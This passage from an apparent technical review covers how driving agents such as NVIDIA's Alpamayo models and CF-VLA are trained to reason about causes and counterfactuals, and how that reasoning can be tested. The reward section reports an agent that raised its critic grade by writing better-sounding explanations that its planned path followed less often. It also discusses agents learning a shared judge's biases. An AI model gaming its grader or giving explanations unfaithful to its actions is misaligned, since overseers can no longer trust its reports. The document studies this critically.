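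The researchers also used GPT-5 to judge the quality of the automatic labels. For 2,000 samples, it answered true-or-false questions about whether the decision was right, whether the causal factors were present and whether they explained the decision. Its judgements matched people's in 92% of cases. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form text. Since the maximum score is 100%, the free-form text must have scored below 43%.

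This is good evidence that the format helps, but weaker evidence of how accurate the labels are. *Alpamayo-R1* reports the improvement but not the two scores used to calculate it. Agreement on true-or-false questions can also be high by chance. If 85% of the correct answers were "true", a judge that always answered "true" would reach 85% agreement. The researchers doubt that perfect agreement is a sensible goal, because the causes of a driving decision are often ambiguous.

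### Learning to write a reason and plan a path

The language model in Alpamayo-R1 is Cosmos-Reason, which NVIDIA had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers to give it some common sense about the physical world. Three more stages of training turn it into a driving agent.

In the first stage, the agent learns to plan a path. NVIDIA converts the 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature in each recorded trajectory into 128 tokens, and the language model learns to predict these in the same way as words. The separate trajectory decoder learns to produce the same values by flow matching, a method closely related to the diffusion models that generate images. During training, a program mixes the recorded values a with random numbers ε:

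aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε,

where t runs from 0 (only random numbers) to 1 (only the recording). The decoder sees the mixture and learns to predict a − ε, the direction that leads from the random numbers to the recording. For example, if the recorded acceleration is −2 m/s² and the random number is 1, the mixture halfway is −0.5 and the right direction is −3. Ten steps of one tenth of this direction lead from 1 to −2.

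On the road there is no recorded future, so the decoder must predict the direction from the language model's cache. Different random starting values can lead to different trajectories, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The car uses the decoder's trajectory, which is smoother and takes less time to produce. The trajectory tokens are still useful in training because they let the language model learn reasons and movements as one sequence.

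In the second stage, the agent learns to imitate the Chain of Causation labels. The training increases the probability of the labelled trace and the recorded path, given what the car observed. This probability has two parts:

log P(trace, path | observations) = log P(trace | observations) + log P(path | observations, trace).

The first part improves when the agent writes what the annotator wrote. The second improves when the agent predicts the driver's path after reading the label. Neither part forces the predicted path to depend on the trace, since the agent may be able to predict the path from the images alone.

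NVIDIA's researchers list several weaknesses of this stage. The agent can copy errors from the automatic labels or memorise common phrases. It may mention causes that are not in the images, and its planned path may contradict its text. In one example, the agent wrote that it would accelerate after stopping at a stop sign, but its path stopped halfway and never continued.

### Rewards for the reason, the match and the path

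The third stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a score called the reward. For each scene, the agent produces a group of outputs, each consisting of a trace and a trajectory. Training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. The weight of output i in training is proportional to exp(β(rᵢ − r̄)), where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, and a larger β gives more weight to the best outputs. With β = 1 and rewards of 5, 4 and 3, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A penalty keeps the agent from moving too far from what it learned in the second stage. Because this training takes a lot of compute, the researchers concentrate on scenes in which the agent's probabilities don't match the rewards, and add a similar number of random scenes.

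The reasoning reward comes from another language model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Cosmos-Reason. This critic receives the label, the agent's trace and the last camera images before the decision, and grades the trace from 0 to 5. A 5 means both the behaviour and the causes fully agree with the label, and a 1 means the behaviour is wrong. The researchers expect such models to be better at grading driving explanations than at writing them. But the critic mostly measures agreement with the label, so it may penalise a trace that gives a different but equally good reason and reward one that repeats a labelling error.

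A consistency reward measures whether the agent's reasoning trace matches its planned trajectory. One program converts the trajectory into simple motions, and another extracts the intended manoeuvre from the trace. The reward is 1 if the motions and the manoeuvre agree on both speed and steering, and 0 if they do not or if the second program cannot identify a manoeuvre. The reward does not depend on the stated cause, so an agent that writes "I slow because the pedestrian is crossing" and plans to slow down receives the full reward even if there is no pedestrian.

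The remaining reward depends only on the path. It penalises distance from the recorded human trajectory, collisions with surrounding obstacles, and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes).

The researchers tested combinations of the rewards on a small version of the agent with 0.5 billion parameters. They measured the output that the agent considered most likely:

| Training | Distance from the recorded path (ADE) | Critic's grade for the trace (0 to 5) | Agreement between trace and path (0 to 1) |
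|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of labels only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| With reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| With these and a safety reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 |

The reasoning reward alone raised the critic's grade by 45% but made the path agree less often with the trace. The agent had learned to write better explanations without driving accordingly, which is strong evidence that a good grade for the trace does not guarantee that the trace guides the car. Adding the consistency reward corrected the mismatch and brought the path closer to the human driver's. The safety reward had little effect on these three measures but reduced the share of drives with a close encounter from 6.2% to 3.7%.

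The same critic supplied both the reward and the grades, so the grades may partly reflect that critic's biases. The agreement score has a similar weakness, because it measures what the consistency reward trained. An agent can raise this score by changing either its path or its text to match the other, and the score doesn't show which one changed.

### From Alpamayo 1 to Alpamayo 2 Edge

NVIDIA renamed Alpamayo-R1 as Alpamayo 1 in January 2026. The public version has about 10 billion parameters, most of them in the language model. For Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA kept this size, used a newer language model and added reinforcement learning. This version can also follow navigation instructions given in words, answer questions about the scene and work with different numbers of cameras.

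Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters and can use cameras on all sides of the car. Besides a trace and a trajectory, it can produce meta-actions and draw boxes around the objects it mentions, so a reviewer can see which pedestrian the output refers to. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the training data include about 3.7 million Chain of Causation traces. The size of the increase is unclear because NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025) gives 700,000 traces for the first model, as the original paper does, but NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) gives 3 million for both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5.

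The new model can also write labels for training other agents. NVIDIA used an internal judge model to score how similar these labels were to experts' labels on 8,000 clips. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.652, while Qwen3-VL 32B, a general vision-language model of similar size, scored 0.450. Training on driving labels therefore seems to help considerably, but 0.652 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two experts' labels would be. NVIDIA also reports the same two scores for a question-answering test, so one pair may be a copying error.

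The comparison is less favourable on a public test of driving explanations in unusual situations, where Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433, only slightly more than Alpamayo 1.5 (0.414) and less than the general model GPT-5.5 (0.502). Size and general knowledge may therefore matter as much as millions of specialised labels, at least when the model doesn't have to run in a car.

By default, Alpamayo 2 Super receives the car's future path when it writes a label. If a recording lacks this path, the model can predict one and explain that instead, so its label may explain a manoeuvre that no driver made. NVIDIA offers a separate labelling program that finds the motions and keyframes and writes the labels without human annotation.

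Alpamayo 2 Edge, from November 2026, is a 2-billion-parameter model designed to run in the car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes two changes: the model writes a reasoning trace only when the situation requires one, and its reinforcement learning takes place in closed-loop simulation. The post also introduces AlpaJudge, a trace-scoring model that NVIDIA calibrated against human judgements. One version compares the trace with a reference text, while another needs no reference, so it does not have to treat a particular label as the right answer.

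NVIDIA uses AlpaJudge to evaluate traces, select training examples and provide rewards. Using the same judge for training and evaluation can be a problem, because an agent trained to score well may learn the judge's biases as well as the qualities the judge is meant to measure. A rise in AlpaJudge scores would be more convincing if human experts or a different judge also found an improvement.

### Can an observer know why the driver acted?

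Annotators explain a decision after they have seen it. Under the Chain of Causation rules, they cannot cite a cyclist who appeared after the decision, but they still know that the driver braked, and they search the preceding two seconds for a reason. If there is a pedestrian, they will probably cite the pedestrian. But the video would look the same if the driver had braked because of a siren, a sign further back or a sudden doubt about the route. The "unobserved" mark does not flag these cases, because annotators use it only when they can find no suitable cause.

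Saying that a driver braked because of a pedestrian usually implies that the driver would not have braked otherwise. This is a retrospective counterfactual, and a recording does not show what the driver would have done without the pedestrian. Annotators have to infer this from their general knowledge of how people drive. They will often be right, since most people who brake in front of a pedestrian do so because of the pedestrian. They are more likely to be wrong when a scene contains several good reasons to brake.

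Suppose that 100 drivers stop behind a stationary car at a red light. Sixty brake because of the car, and forty because they have already seen the light. Annotators who follow the rule that favours immediate causes would cite the car in all 100 labels. Careful annotators and an expert would agree on every label, yet forty labels would give the wrong reason for braking. Agreement with experts therefore measures how well the labels follow a shared standard, and it cannot reveal errors that the standard itself produces.

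*AnchorReasoning* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by having annotators with driving experience identify and rank what they themselves would pay attention to in the same situation. The annotators don't have to guess another person's thoughts, though what people think they would notice may differ from what they notice at the wheel.

Labels can also be wrong about the scene. *WorkDrive* (2026) criticizes reasoning labels for coming from language models or fixed templates, with no separate perception system to check them against the scene. This is a fair criticism of purely automatic labels, but it overlooks the ones that people write for NVIDIA. *WorkDrive* gives the labelling model facts about roadworks to direct it to the right objects. These facts can show that there was a row of cones, but not whether the driver slowed down because of it.

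A plausible cause may be good enough for learning to drive. An agent that learns to slow down for pedestrians benefits even if some of the original drivers were braking for something else. A plausible cause could even be more useful than the driver's actual reason if the driver did the right thing for a poor reason.

These labels cannot provide what an agent would need to learn to explain its own decisions. Even a perfect record of a human driver's reasons would describe how the driver decided, and the agent decides by a different process. Researchers can get the real reasons for a decision by taking labels from a rule-based planner, whose rules they can read, but those reasons still explain the planner's decisions rather than the agent's.

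## How are driving agents trained to ask what would happen otherwise?

A recorded drive shows what the driver did and what followed, but not what would have followed if the driver had braked later or changed lanes. An agent trained on labels that explain the recorded decision still sees few bad plans and never learns where one would have led. Researchers therefore add examples of alternative actions to the training data. For OmniDrive, SimLingo and C-CoT, a program calculates where an alternative would lead. For Counterfactual VLA (CF-VLA), a large language model explains what is wrong with the agent's own plan.

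### Simulating what the driver did not do

Wang and colleagues built OmniDrive from the nuScenes recordings. They grouped the recorded trajectories into types such as stopping, accelerating and turning left, and simulated these types in each scene. A program uses the dataset's annotations to check whether the car would hit something, leave the road or run a red light. The annotations do not cover every traffic rule, so GPT-4 also judges each manoeuvre from the images and a written description. It then turns the results into questions and answers. People checked its output for a selection of scenes and adjusted the checklist and prompts before the researchers processed the rest.

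Omni-L, a model that feeds camera features into a language model through a small connecting network, planned safer paths after training on these data. In open-loop tests without the car's motion as an input, the share of its trajectories that led to a collision fell from 3.22% to 1.90%, and the share that crossed the edge of the road fell from 3.90% to 3.29%. It is unclear how much the what-if questions contributed, because the added data also include scene descriptions, lists of objects to watch and explanations of the recorded decision. UniAD, which has no language model, had a far lower collision rate of 0.77% under the same conditions. With the car's motion as an input, Omni-L's collision rate was 0.35%, almost the same as the 0.37% of Ego-MLP, which uses no camera input.

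Omni-L's answers to the what-if questions were not very reliable. It recognised 71% of the simulated paths that led to a collision, but only 34% of its collision warnings were correct. An agent that acted on every warning would often brake unnecessarily. More caution may partly explain the lower collision rate, since Oh and Lee found that training on OmniDrive's what-if data makes planned paths more conservative.

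An agent can answer a question about a manoeuvre correctly without connecting the words to a path. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why recordings do not teach this connection. If the instruction "turn left" always accompanies images of a car about to turn left, a network can predict the path from the images and ignore the instruction. The paper's solution, action dreaming, pairs the same images with several instructions and a different path for each.

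The original drives come from a rule-based driver in CARLA, a driving simulator. A program changes the car's speed or route, calculates the new path from a simple model of steering, and checks for collisions with other road users, who repeat their recorded movements. The new paths include lane changes onto the pavement and driving straight at a traffic cone. The agent learns to respond to instructions in two modes. When a "dreaming" flag is on, it plans a path that matches the instruction, however dangerous, but the car does not carry it out. When the flag is off, the agent must judge whether the instruction is safe and reject it if not.

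In a simulated town absent from its action-dreaming data, SimLingo followed 73% of the instructions. A version trained only on the simulator's standard navigation commands averaged 24.5% over the five types of instruction (the text of *SimLingo* gives 28.2%) and followed 3% of the instructions to change lanes. Action dreaming therefore taught the agent to match instructions to paths.

Action dreaming had much less effect on driving. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, SimLingo's driving score was 85.1 with action dreaming, 84.4 without it and 84.7 without any language training. These differences are no larger than those between repeated training runs. Having the model comment on the situation before planning made no significant difference either. An agent has to connect words with paths before verbal reasoning can guide the car, but this connection alone does not seem to improve its driving.

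In both OmniDrive and SimLingo, the other simulated road users do not react to what the simulated car does. Suppose a recorded driver keeps a steady speed with another car close behind. If the simulated car brakes instead, the car behind continues along its recorded path and runs into it. The program could label sensible braking as a collision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and hope to use simulators with reactive traffic.

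### Comparing nine plans

*C-CoT* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to compare a fixed set of plans before choosing one. The agent first describes the scene, picks out the most dangerous road user and estimates the current risk. It then estimates the risk of each plan and writes its choice and a trajectory. In each plan, the car accelerates, keeps its speed or slows down for the first second, then takes one of the same three options for the next two seconds. This gives nine plans, all with the same steering.

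A program labels each combination as safe or unsafe for the training data. The criterion is time to collision, which is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A plan is unsafe if this time falls below 3 seconds. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s, 20 m behind a vehicle that holds a steady 8 m/s, and it speeds up or slows down at 2 m/s². The smallest time to collision during the next three seconds is then:

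| First second | Then accelerate | Then keep speed | Then slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | collision | 0.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Keep speed | 0.5 s | 2.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Slow down | 1.5 s | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |

Only three of the nine plans are safe. The car can safely wait a second before slowing down, but it cannot safely accelerate first, even if it slows down afterwards. A tree can show how long the car can delay an action, which a single question such as "What if I slow down?" does not.

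The training data come from DeepAccident, a collection of simulated crashes and near-crashes at junctions, based on pre-crash reports from the US road safety agency. Tian and colleagues took 2,496 samples from it, 948 of which involve a collision. They trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters on four fifths of the scenes and tested it on the rest. Its trajectories led to a collision in 3.52% of cases, versus 5.03% for the same model without this training. But the untrained model was given only a prompt, so the difference mostly reflects practice at the task.

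A better test of the what-if step is to leave it out of the trained model. Doing so raised the collision rate only from 3.52% to 3.69%, a difference of about one collision in roughly 500 test samples. The model also recognised fewer dangerous scenes without the step (78.0% instead of 81.9%), which is slightly better evidence that the step helps.

The agent receives images and the recent positions of all vehicles within 30 m. A short program could estimate times to collision from these positions without a language model. The language model would be more useful where the danger depends on things that positions don't show, such as a pedestrian looking at a phone. The time-to-collision labels do not teach it to recognise such things.

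### Criticising and revising a plan

*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents CF-VLA, an NVIDIA model that can revise its own plan before it produces a trajectory. It resembles Alpamayo-R1 in design and uses a language model with 3 billion parameters. Its inputs are the car's recent motion and two seconds of video from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto.

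The agent first writes a plan for the next 6.4 seconds in meta-actions, each with a start and end time. Separate lists cover speed (accelerate, decelerate, keep speed, wait or reverse), turning, and lane changes. The agent then writes either "Action", followed by the trajectory, or "Thinking", followed by a criticism of the plan, a revised plan and the trajectory.

In one example, a pedestrian has almost finished crossing at a junction, and a queue of cars is waiting beyond it. The agent first plans to accelerate from a standstill for 1.8 seconds and then keep its speed. It then criticizes this plan, citing the pedestrian and a yield sign, and recommends slowing down briefly. In the revised plan, the car accelerates for 1.5 seconds, holds its speed and slows down between 2.3 and 2.8 seconds. This trajectory is close to that of the human driver, who also slowed down to join the queue.

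Before it can learn to criticise, the agent needs to know how to plan. Peng and colleagues first trained it on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, and then on 3,000 hours for which a program had derived meta-actions from the recorded motion. They produced the criticisms in three steps:

1. Rollout: The agent plans six trajectories for each training scene from its own meta-actions, and six more from the correct ones, meaning those that describe what the human driver did.
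2. Filter: A program selects the scenes in which the correct meta-actions would repair the path. The best trajectory from the agent's own meta-actions must be more than 0.5 m from the recorded path on average, and the best one from the correct meta-actions must be closer.
3. Label: A larger vision-language model with 72 billion parameters receives the video and both sets of meta-actions. It writes up to 80 words on why the agent's plan is worse and how to change it.

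For example, if the error is 1.8 m with the agent's own meta-actions and 0.6 m with the correct ones, the program selects the scene. If the errors are 1.8 m and 1.9 m, it does not, because the agent's choice of manoeuvre was not the problem. If the agent's own error is only 0.4 m, there is little to improve.

The procedure yields about 200,000 examples, each with a poor plan, a criticism, the correct plan and the recorded path. The training score excludes the poor plan so the agent doesn't learn to repeat the mistake. Peng and colleagues then put the newly trained CF-VLA through the same three steps in a second round.

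No step calculates what would have happened if the car had followed the poor plan. The larger model is given the preferred answer and must produce a reason for it, with instructions not to reveal that it has seen the answer. It can therefore cite the wrong cause, as human annotators can when they explain a decision they have already seen. The agent also learns to correct any difference from the human driver, even a safe one. In one scene, the first plan was to turn left at constant speed through an empty junction with a green light. This was safe, but the criticism was that the car should accelerate, as the human driver had done.

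### What CF-VLA achieved

The main comparison uses about 73,000 validation samples. For each model, Peng and colleagues measured the average displacement error of the best of six trajectories (minimum ADE) and the mean error of all six (average ADE). They counted a collision when a planned trajectory met the recorded path of another road user within five seconds. None of these models received the route:

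| Model | Minimum ADE | Average ADE | Collision rate | Outputs with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.928 m | 1.828 m | 0.0244 | 0% |
| With meta-actions | 0.841 m | 1.622 m | 0.0224 | 0% |
| With meta-actions and reasoning every time | 0.802 m | 1.561 m | 0.0206 | 100% |
| CF-VLA, first round | 0.765 m | 1.561 m | 0.0191 | 14.8% |
| CF-VLA, second round | 0.765 m | 1.503 m | 0.0194 | 8.3% |

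Second-round CF-VLA had a collision rate of 0.0194, 20.5% lower than the trajectory-only model's 0.0244. However, the trajectory-only model also lacks CF-VLA's meta-actions. CF-VLA's rate was 13% lower than that of the model with meta-actions but no reasoning, and 6% lower than that of the model that always writes ordinary reasoning. In a separate comparison of models that received the route, the rate fell 11%, from 0.0196 to 0.0174. Peng and colleagues also mention reductions of 25% to 30%, but these compare CF-VLA with a route to the trajectory-only model without one.

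Even the 13% improvement is noticeable, at about three fewer collisions per 1,000 trajectories, and the test is large enough that the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance in which scenes were chosen. But all the tests were open-loop, and outside researchers cannot repeat them because the data are private to NVIDIA.

### Where the improvement comes from

Peng and colleagues also tested several variants, which help to separate the effect of the criticism from that of the additional training. They again worked without route information, and the CF-VLA versions here are from the first round:

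| Version | Minimum ADE | Average ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-actions, before further training | 0.841 m | 1.622 m |
| Retrained on the selected scenes without the criticism | 0.791 m | 1.504 m |
| CF-VLA, with thinking switched off | 0.790 m | 1.489 m |
| CF-VLA, free to choose | 0.765 m | 1.561 m |
| CF-VLA, forced to think every time | 0.932 m | 2.114 m |
| Meta-actions, with the correct ones supplied | 0.483 m | 0.997 m |

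Retraining the meta-action model on the selected scenes without the criticism reduced its minimum ADE from 0.841 m to 0.791 m. CF-VLA reached 0.765 m, so this retraining achieved about two thirds of the same improvement. With thinking switched off, the finished CF-VLA scores almost the same, at 0.790 m. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from extra practice on scenes where the agent had chosen the wrong manoeuvre. Some of it may come from longer training, because these comparisons do not separate the effect of training length from that of the choice of scenes.

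The remaining third appears only in the minimum ADE. By average ADE, first-round CF-VLA (1.561 m) was worse than both the model retrained without criticism (1.504 m) and its own version without thinking (1.489 m). Thinking may make the six trajectories more varied. For example, if all six had an error of 1.4 m and then one improved to 0.9 m while the other five worsened to 1.6 m, the minimum would fall to 0.9 m but the average would rise to almost 1.5 m. A car can follow only one trajectory, so this would not help it. The second round brought CF-VLA's average ADE down to 1.503 m, about the same as one round of retraining achieved without criticism.

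Peng and colleagues do not give collision rates for these variants, so the criticism may prevent collisions in a way that neither distance measure shows. Without those rates, there is good evidence for their method of selecting scenes but little for the criticism itself.

The results also support the use of meta-actions. Supplying the correct ones reduced the minimum ADE to 0.483 m, and CF-VLA achieved about a fifth of that reduction. No agent could reliably reach 0.483 m, because the correct meta-actions come from the recorded future, but the result shows that many errors begin with the choice of manoeuvre. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses meta-actions more simply, with a program that checks whether the planned trajectory matches them. With only 2 billion parameters, it set a record on a test using Waymo's driving data.

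### When thinking helps

Forced thinking raised the minimum ADE from 0.765 m to 0.932 m, slightly worse than the trajectory-only model. The revisions caused this, lowering the overlap between the agent's meta-actions and the human driver's from 0.913 to 0.857 on a scale from 0 to 1. A likely reason is that nearly all the criticisms in the training data follow a poor plan, so an agent that has to write a criticism tends to find fault with good plans too.

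Two failures show how this can happen. In the first, the agent planned to stay in its lane, as the human driver did. In its criticism, it described the left lane as less congested, and it then revised the plan to move over for no good reason. In the second, the car was waiting because another vehicle was cutting in ahead. The agent planned to move off after about three seconds, but in its criticism it misidentified the cause of the wait as a red light, and it revised the plan to stay still for the full 6.4 seconds. The human driver pulled away after 4.5 seconds.

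When the agent was free to choose, it thought in 14.8% of outputs after the first round and 8.3% after the second. With route information, the figures were 21.9% and 12.3%. It thought more often before lane changes and turns and near pedestrians or cyclists, and rarely when it was only following another vehicle. It thought most often where the trajectory errors were largest, so it seems to have learned to recognise when its first plan is doubtful. The agent learned this from a mixture of examples in which only the selected scenes contain a criticism, without Peng and colleagues programming a rule for it.

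More thinking did not reliably improve the plans. When Peng and colleagues doubled the weight of the criticisms in training, the agent thought in 23.4% of outputs instead of 14.8%, and its trajectories became slightly less accurate. They also trained a version with a criticism for every scene that had meta-action labels. With route information, this version thought in 67% of outputs, compared with 22% for the version trained on selected scenes. Its minimum ADE was slightly worse (0.681 m instead of 0.671 m), but its average ADE was slightly better (1.419 m instead of 1.457 m). Peng and colleagues conclude that selecting the scenes is crucial, which is too strong given that the two versions were similarly accurate. Selection does let the agent think in a third as many outputs, which is an advantage for a car that has to plan several times a second.

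### What a driver needs to ask, and when

All four methods teach an agent to answer forward what-if questions, which belong to Pearl's level of intervention. They differ in where the training answers come from:

| Method | Question the agent learns to answer | Source of the training answers |
|---|---|---|
| OmniDrive | What could happen if the car took this path? | Simulated paths, which a program and GPT-4 check |
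| SimLingo | Which path matches this instruction, and is it safe? | Simulated paths among recorded traffic |
| C-CoT | Which of these nine plans are safe? | A rule about time to collision |
| CF-VLA | What is wrong with this plan, and how should it change? | A language model that knows what the human driver did |

Oh and Lee also place the reasoning of OmniDrive and CF-VLA at the level of intervention. CF-VLA is the least clear case because "What would happen if I followed this plan?" is an interventional question, but the training data never include the plan's actual or simulated result. The agent learns which changes bring its plans closer to human driving in similar scenes, which is an association. It can therefore criticize a plan by convincingly predicting a collision, even though it has never received feedback on whether such predictions are right.

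An agent that could answer forward questions well would not need retrospective counterfactuals to choose its next action. It has to find the action a with the lowest expected harm,

E[harm | do(a), o],

where o stands for everything the agent has observed so far. Past events matter because they are evidence about the present. In the braking example from the first section, the road was wet with probability 0.1, and a car travelling at 12 m/s would hit the pedestrian only on a wet road. Suppose the driver touches the brakes earlier on and the car slows at 4 m/s² instead of 8. The road must be wet, so the risk of continuing at 12 m/s rises from 0.1 to 1. This inference resembles the first step of a retrospective counterfactual, but the driver uses it to answer a question about the next few seconds.

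Retrospective counterfactuals are more useful after an accident. Suppose a simulated car has hit the pedestrian at 12 m/s, and an engineer wants to know whether a limit of 10 m/s would have prevented it. Finding no collisions in 20 new simulations at 10 m/s wouldn't settle the question. Only one road in ten is wet, so even at 12 m/s there is a 12% chance of no collision in 20 runs (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If she replays the accident on the same wet road at 10 m/s, she needs only one run. In a longer drive, she could change one decision at a time to find out which ones mattered.

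Training on such answers can teach an agent choices that look right only in hindsight. A replay might show that swerving left would have prevented a crash because the left lane was empty. If the agent's cameras could not see that lane, training on the replay would teach it to swerve into lanes it cannot see. Before training on the replay, the engineer should also ask the forward question of how swerving would usually have turned out, given what the agent could see.

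Some existing methods already use hindsight in their training data. When a sample ends in a collision, Tian and colleagues train C-CoT on a safe path that avoids it. SimLingo's safety labels depend on where the other road users went, so the labeling program may label a path as safe only because a pedestrian happened to stop. The agent has to predict the label without knowing that the pedestrian will stop.

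### Imagining outcomes in words or in a world model

CF-VLA predicts the result of a plan in words. Other systems use a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop depending on what the car does. *VITAL*, a 2026 paper on driving planners, describes several that evaluate candidate plans this way. Drive-WM generates videos of what the cameras would show under each plan, WoTE predicts a top-down map of the scene, and DA-WAM predicts a compressed representation of the future for each plan.

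Peng and colleagues prefer to keep the check inside the agent, arguing that an external model can evaluate a plan but cannot help the agent understand its own reasoning. For safety, though, evaluating the plan is more urgent, and a separate model has an advantage because CF-VLA uses the same network and images to plan and to criticise the plan. If the network misses a pedestrian when planning, it will probably miss her again when criticising the plan. A separate world model may detect her, but running it takes extra computing time, and one trained on the same recordings could miss her too.

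World models can also be more precise than language. In the braking example, a car travelling at 10 m/s on the wet road stops in time, but at 11 m/s it hits the pedestrian. The advice to "slow down" from 12 m/s fits both speeds, while a model that predicts positions can distinguish them if its predictions are accurate enough. Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that language is poorly suited to describing how several road users move through space. They also mention the problems of delay and of paths that contradict the text.

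The agent LCDrive reasons without words. It proposes one second of motion, predicts where the nearest road users will then be relative to the car, proposes the next second, and so on. By default it explores two such futures before planning the final trajectory. It learns from recordings to make these predictions, which are lists of numbers. During training, a program recalculates the recorded positions of the other road users relative to the car's imagined position. As in OmniDrive and SimLingo, the other road users therefore do not react to the imagined plan.

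Tan and colleagues found that LCDrive was faster and planned better trajectories than a version that reasoned in text. This is evidence that an agent can benefit from comparing futures without describing them in words. It is weaker evidence that reasoning in text makes planning worse, because LCDrive also learned from the positions of other road users, which may account for some of the improvement.

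People can read CF-VLA's criticisms, but they cannot read LCDrive's reasoning directly. However, a world model's predictions can be easier to test than written criticisms. If it predicts that a cyclist will be 8 m ahead in one second, a program can compare this with the cyclist's actual position, at least for the plan that the car carries out. A program cannot check a sentence such as "this could lead to a collision" in this way. Words are better for knowledge that is hard to express as positions, for example that children may run out from behind a stopped school bus.

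*Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to generate images of the near future and then reason about them. For robot arms, *Verify2Act* (2026) separates these tasks more strictly. A vision-language model proposes a few plans, a world model predicts their results, and a third component scores the predictions before the arm moves.

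A similar division could work for cars. The language model would suggest which alternatives and dangers to consider, and the world model would calculate the distances and speeds. The hardest part would be predicting how other people react to the car. Recordings show how people reacted to what the driver did, but contain little evidence of how they would have reacted to a manoeuvre the driver avoided.

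## How can causal reasoning in a driving agent be tested?

Training on causal labels and what-if questions teaches an agent to write about causes. Neither a good driving score nor a convincing explanation shows that the agent uses those causes to decide how to drive. Ego-MLP scored well without camera input, and training with NVIDIA's reasoning reward produced reasoning traces that received higher grades but matched the agent's path less often.

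When an agent drives better after learning to reason, the cause is unclear because, as Oh and Lee point out, driving scores cannot distinguish better reasoning from a better shortcut. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves the agent's decisions. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, writing a reasoning trace might improve decisions only because it gives the network more computation before it plans, whatever the words mean.

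### Plausible, grounded and faithful reasons

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on human explanations, whose output can sound convincing but isn't guaranteed to be faithful. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. Where explanations have legal consequences, as they could after a crash, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

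Grounding is a separate property, because a faithful reason can be wrong about the scene. Suppose an agent mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, brakes because of it and writes that a pedestrian is crossing. The trace reflects what produced the decision, but there is no pedestrian. A reason can also be faithful and grounded but implausible, such as "I slow because of the billboard". Such a reason is useful to an engineer because it reveals a fault. Cho, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stress in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* that good grounding does not guarantee good driving either.

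People can judge grounding and plausibility, but faithfulness is harder to check because nobody can directly observe how the model decides. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

Consistency is one indirect measure of causal reasoning. Foutter and colleagues divide the agent's output into a scene description, a justification, a meta-action and a trajectory. A judge model then checks five pairs for agreement, such as the images with the description and the justification with the trajectory. These checks are easy to run because they need only the agent's normal output, and a failure is informative. But an agent can pass all five and still compute its trajectory directly from the images. A tester has to intervene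 to find out whether the reasoning trace influences the trajectory.

### Questions with known answers

The simplest way to test an agent's causal knowledge is to ask it questions. Chembu and colleagues do this with 7,285 questions about real scenes. To determine the right answers, they first classify what is visible as active, dormant or a distractor. A road user, sign or light is active if removing it from the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it has no influence now but a single realistic change, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, could give it influence within half a second. Everything else is a distractor. At a junction, the green light may be active, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing may be dormant, and a van parked at the roadside may be a distractor.

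Asking an agent about distractors is as important as asking it about real causes. An agent that treats every large, nearby object as a cause will often be right about the car ahead, so its mistake shows only when it is asked about an irrelevant object, such as a parked van.

The answers are based on judgement. A language model drafted a diagram of the causes in each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the diagrams. A later check of 365 questions found errors in 0.8% of them. The answers therefore seem careful, but nobody could confirm them by rerunning the original drive without the green light.

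Scores also need to be compared with random guessing. About five sixths of the questions have two possible answers and the rest have four, so random guesses would be right 45.8% of the time. An agent that knows something about causes could still score lower, because Chembu and colleagues count an answer as wrong if their program cannot interpret it, and an agent that has learned to write only driving traces may not keep to the required format.

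A correct answer shows that the agent can name a cause when asked, but not that this knowledge affects its path. A learner driver may likewise pass the theory test and still miss a stop sign.

### Changing the scene

Testers can find out what an agent responds to by changing the scene and running the agent again. If the agent slows because of a pedestrian, it should no longer slow when they remove her, but it should still slow when they remove only an irrelevant object. The second test is essential because an agent that reacts to every edit would pass the first.

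Oh and Lee made this comparison with their accident videos and added a third condition, in which they hid patches of background. They also showed the videos to people, which checks whether hiding the supposed cause removes the reason to brake.

Testers can also edit a scene to add a cause for slowing down. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes edits that turn 193 green lights red and add 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs. After these edits, the agent's new path should be shorter or include braking, so testers can check how the path changed as well as whether it did.

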